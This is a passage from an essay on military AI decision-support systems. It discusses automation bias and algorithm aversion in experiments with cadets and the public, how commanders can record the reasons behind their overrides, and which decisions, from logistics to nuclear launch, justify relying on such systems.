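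Military researchers worry about automation bias, which is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and about its opposite, algorithm aversion. Both may have contributed to deaths. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) write that the Patriot crews that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three people, followed a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) use the *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner, as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. This slightly overstates what the system did. It had recorded the climb and a civilian transponder code, but the crew still had to work out what the aircraft was.

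Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. The participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Among those given AI advice, people with the least background in AI switched about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. People who know a little about AI may therefore defer to it most readily. But these rates include switches to the right answer, so they don't show which group made the most mistakes.

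In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age who had been to university. On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer because of AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, about the same as the public's 45.1 percent.

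The 44.4 percent figure probably overstates the cadets' reluctance to follow correct advice. Each cadet saw five easy pictures and received AI advice on about 44 percent of them, which makes about 520 trials in all. The results cover 516, so they seem to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right had no reason to switch, but would count as having rejected correct advice.

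The cadets switched in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. The effect of testing is encouraging for London's position, since it suggests that future officers will pay attention to a test record if they have one. But the advice in both experiments was wrong about half the time, however well tested the adviser was supposed to be, so the results can't show whether officers gain or lose by overriding a system that really is better than they are.

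Evidence from serving personnel is thinner. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers trusted AI more when its purpose wasn't lethal and when humans kept some control. The survey measured attitudes, and the officers might behave differently when given a real recommendation.

Some of the caution that Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* showed about high-casualty strikes may be reasonable, because a mistake does more harm when many civilians are nearby. Their caution is a bias only if they would have accepted the same recommendation from an equally accurate human analyst.

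### Recording the reason

Armies could learn much more about overrides from their own records. The colonel should write hers before she knows how the crossing went, because people who know the result tend to remember having expected it. A few lines would be enough:

"The system ranked the centre first, and the staff ranked the north first. The system did better than the staff in trials, 75 to 60. I put the chance that the trials don't apply here at 30 percent, because there may be guns on the hill. I judged failure in the centre to be four times as bad as failure in the north. The drone detected no guns. I judged a changed version of the central plan to be about equal to the northern plan, and I chose the north."

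She should add the time and the software version, and save the inputs. Her superior can then question how bad she judged failure to be, or her estimate about the guns, even if the crossing succeeds.

An army should keep these notes for recommendations its officers follow as well as those they reject. Suppose its officers override a vehicle classifier 200 times and later learn what each vehicle was. If they were right 130 times, they evidently know something the classifier doesn't, and engineers should find out what. If they were right only 60 times, the army should make them give a specific reason before they override it again. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a plan that wasn't used, but the staff can at least simulate both plans using what they have since learned about the enemy.

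### What different cases support

The same procedure can justify following a system almost automatically in one kind of decision and ignoring it in another. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* suggests that machines may be able to replace people where a problem is well defined and relevant data is plentiful, but describes such situations as rare in war. The choice also depends on how easily a commander can undo a mistake and what the law requires of her.

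| Case | Can testers score it? | Can the commander undo it? | Main legal duty | What a good record supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor classification: is this a tank? | Yes, over thousands of known cases | Yes, until somebody acts on it | Verify the target before any attack | Following it by default in tested conditions |
| Logistics: how much fuel to send | Yes, often within days | Usually | Few duties under the rules on attacks | Following it, with spot checks and a reserve |
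| Manoeuvre: where to cross | Partly, in simulators and a few exercises | Rarely, once the brigade is committed | Constant care to spare civilians | Weighing it against the staff's plan and the cost of failure |
| Strike on a person | Partly, because the truth is often unknown or disputed | No | Verify, presume civilian status in case of doubt, avoid excessive harm | Treating it as a lead to investigate; relying on it alone only if no further check is feasible and the record is very strong |
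| Nuclear use | No | No | All the rules on attacks | Never launching because of it |

A case can move from one row to another. A wrong fuel estimate is usually easy to correct, but not if the lorries are on the far bank and the enemy has just destroyed the bridge. A label on a vehicle becomes much harder to undo if guns fire as soon as the label appears on the screen.

Even a very reliable system may have been tested on only part of the decision to strike a person. Wood points out that a system might reliably find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them without taking account of civilians nearby. A system that strikes less reliably could be more ethical if it destroys fewer targets because its designers made it hold fire near civilians, but an army that compared the two by targets destroyed would buy the less ethical one.

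According to *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, legal writing about verification has mostly focused on operators, including how long they have to decide and what biases they bring. But an operator with 20 seconds to decide can't make up for a bad list of names. An army that wants officers to treat each name as a lead has to limit how many names it gives them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) is also concerned that these systems let armies find and attack lawful targets faster and on a larger scale. Officers may judge each of 1,000 strikes correctly without anyone having decided whether to carry out that many.

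The case for rejecting a black-box recommendation is clearest when the recommendation is to use nuclear weapons. Boothby, writing for the Lieber Institute, suggests that a system may need a perfect test score here, but no test could give it one because there is no set of past nuclear wars on which to score a recommendation to launch. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

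An alarm from even a very accurate warning system would be weak grounds for launching nuclear weapons. Suppose the system never misses a real attack and raises a false alarm only once in 1,000 days, while the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real, so a leader who launched on the alarm alone would almost certainly be starting a nuclear war by mistake.
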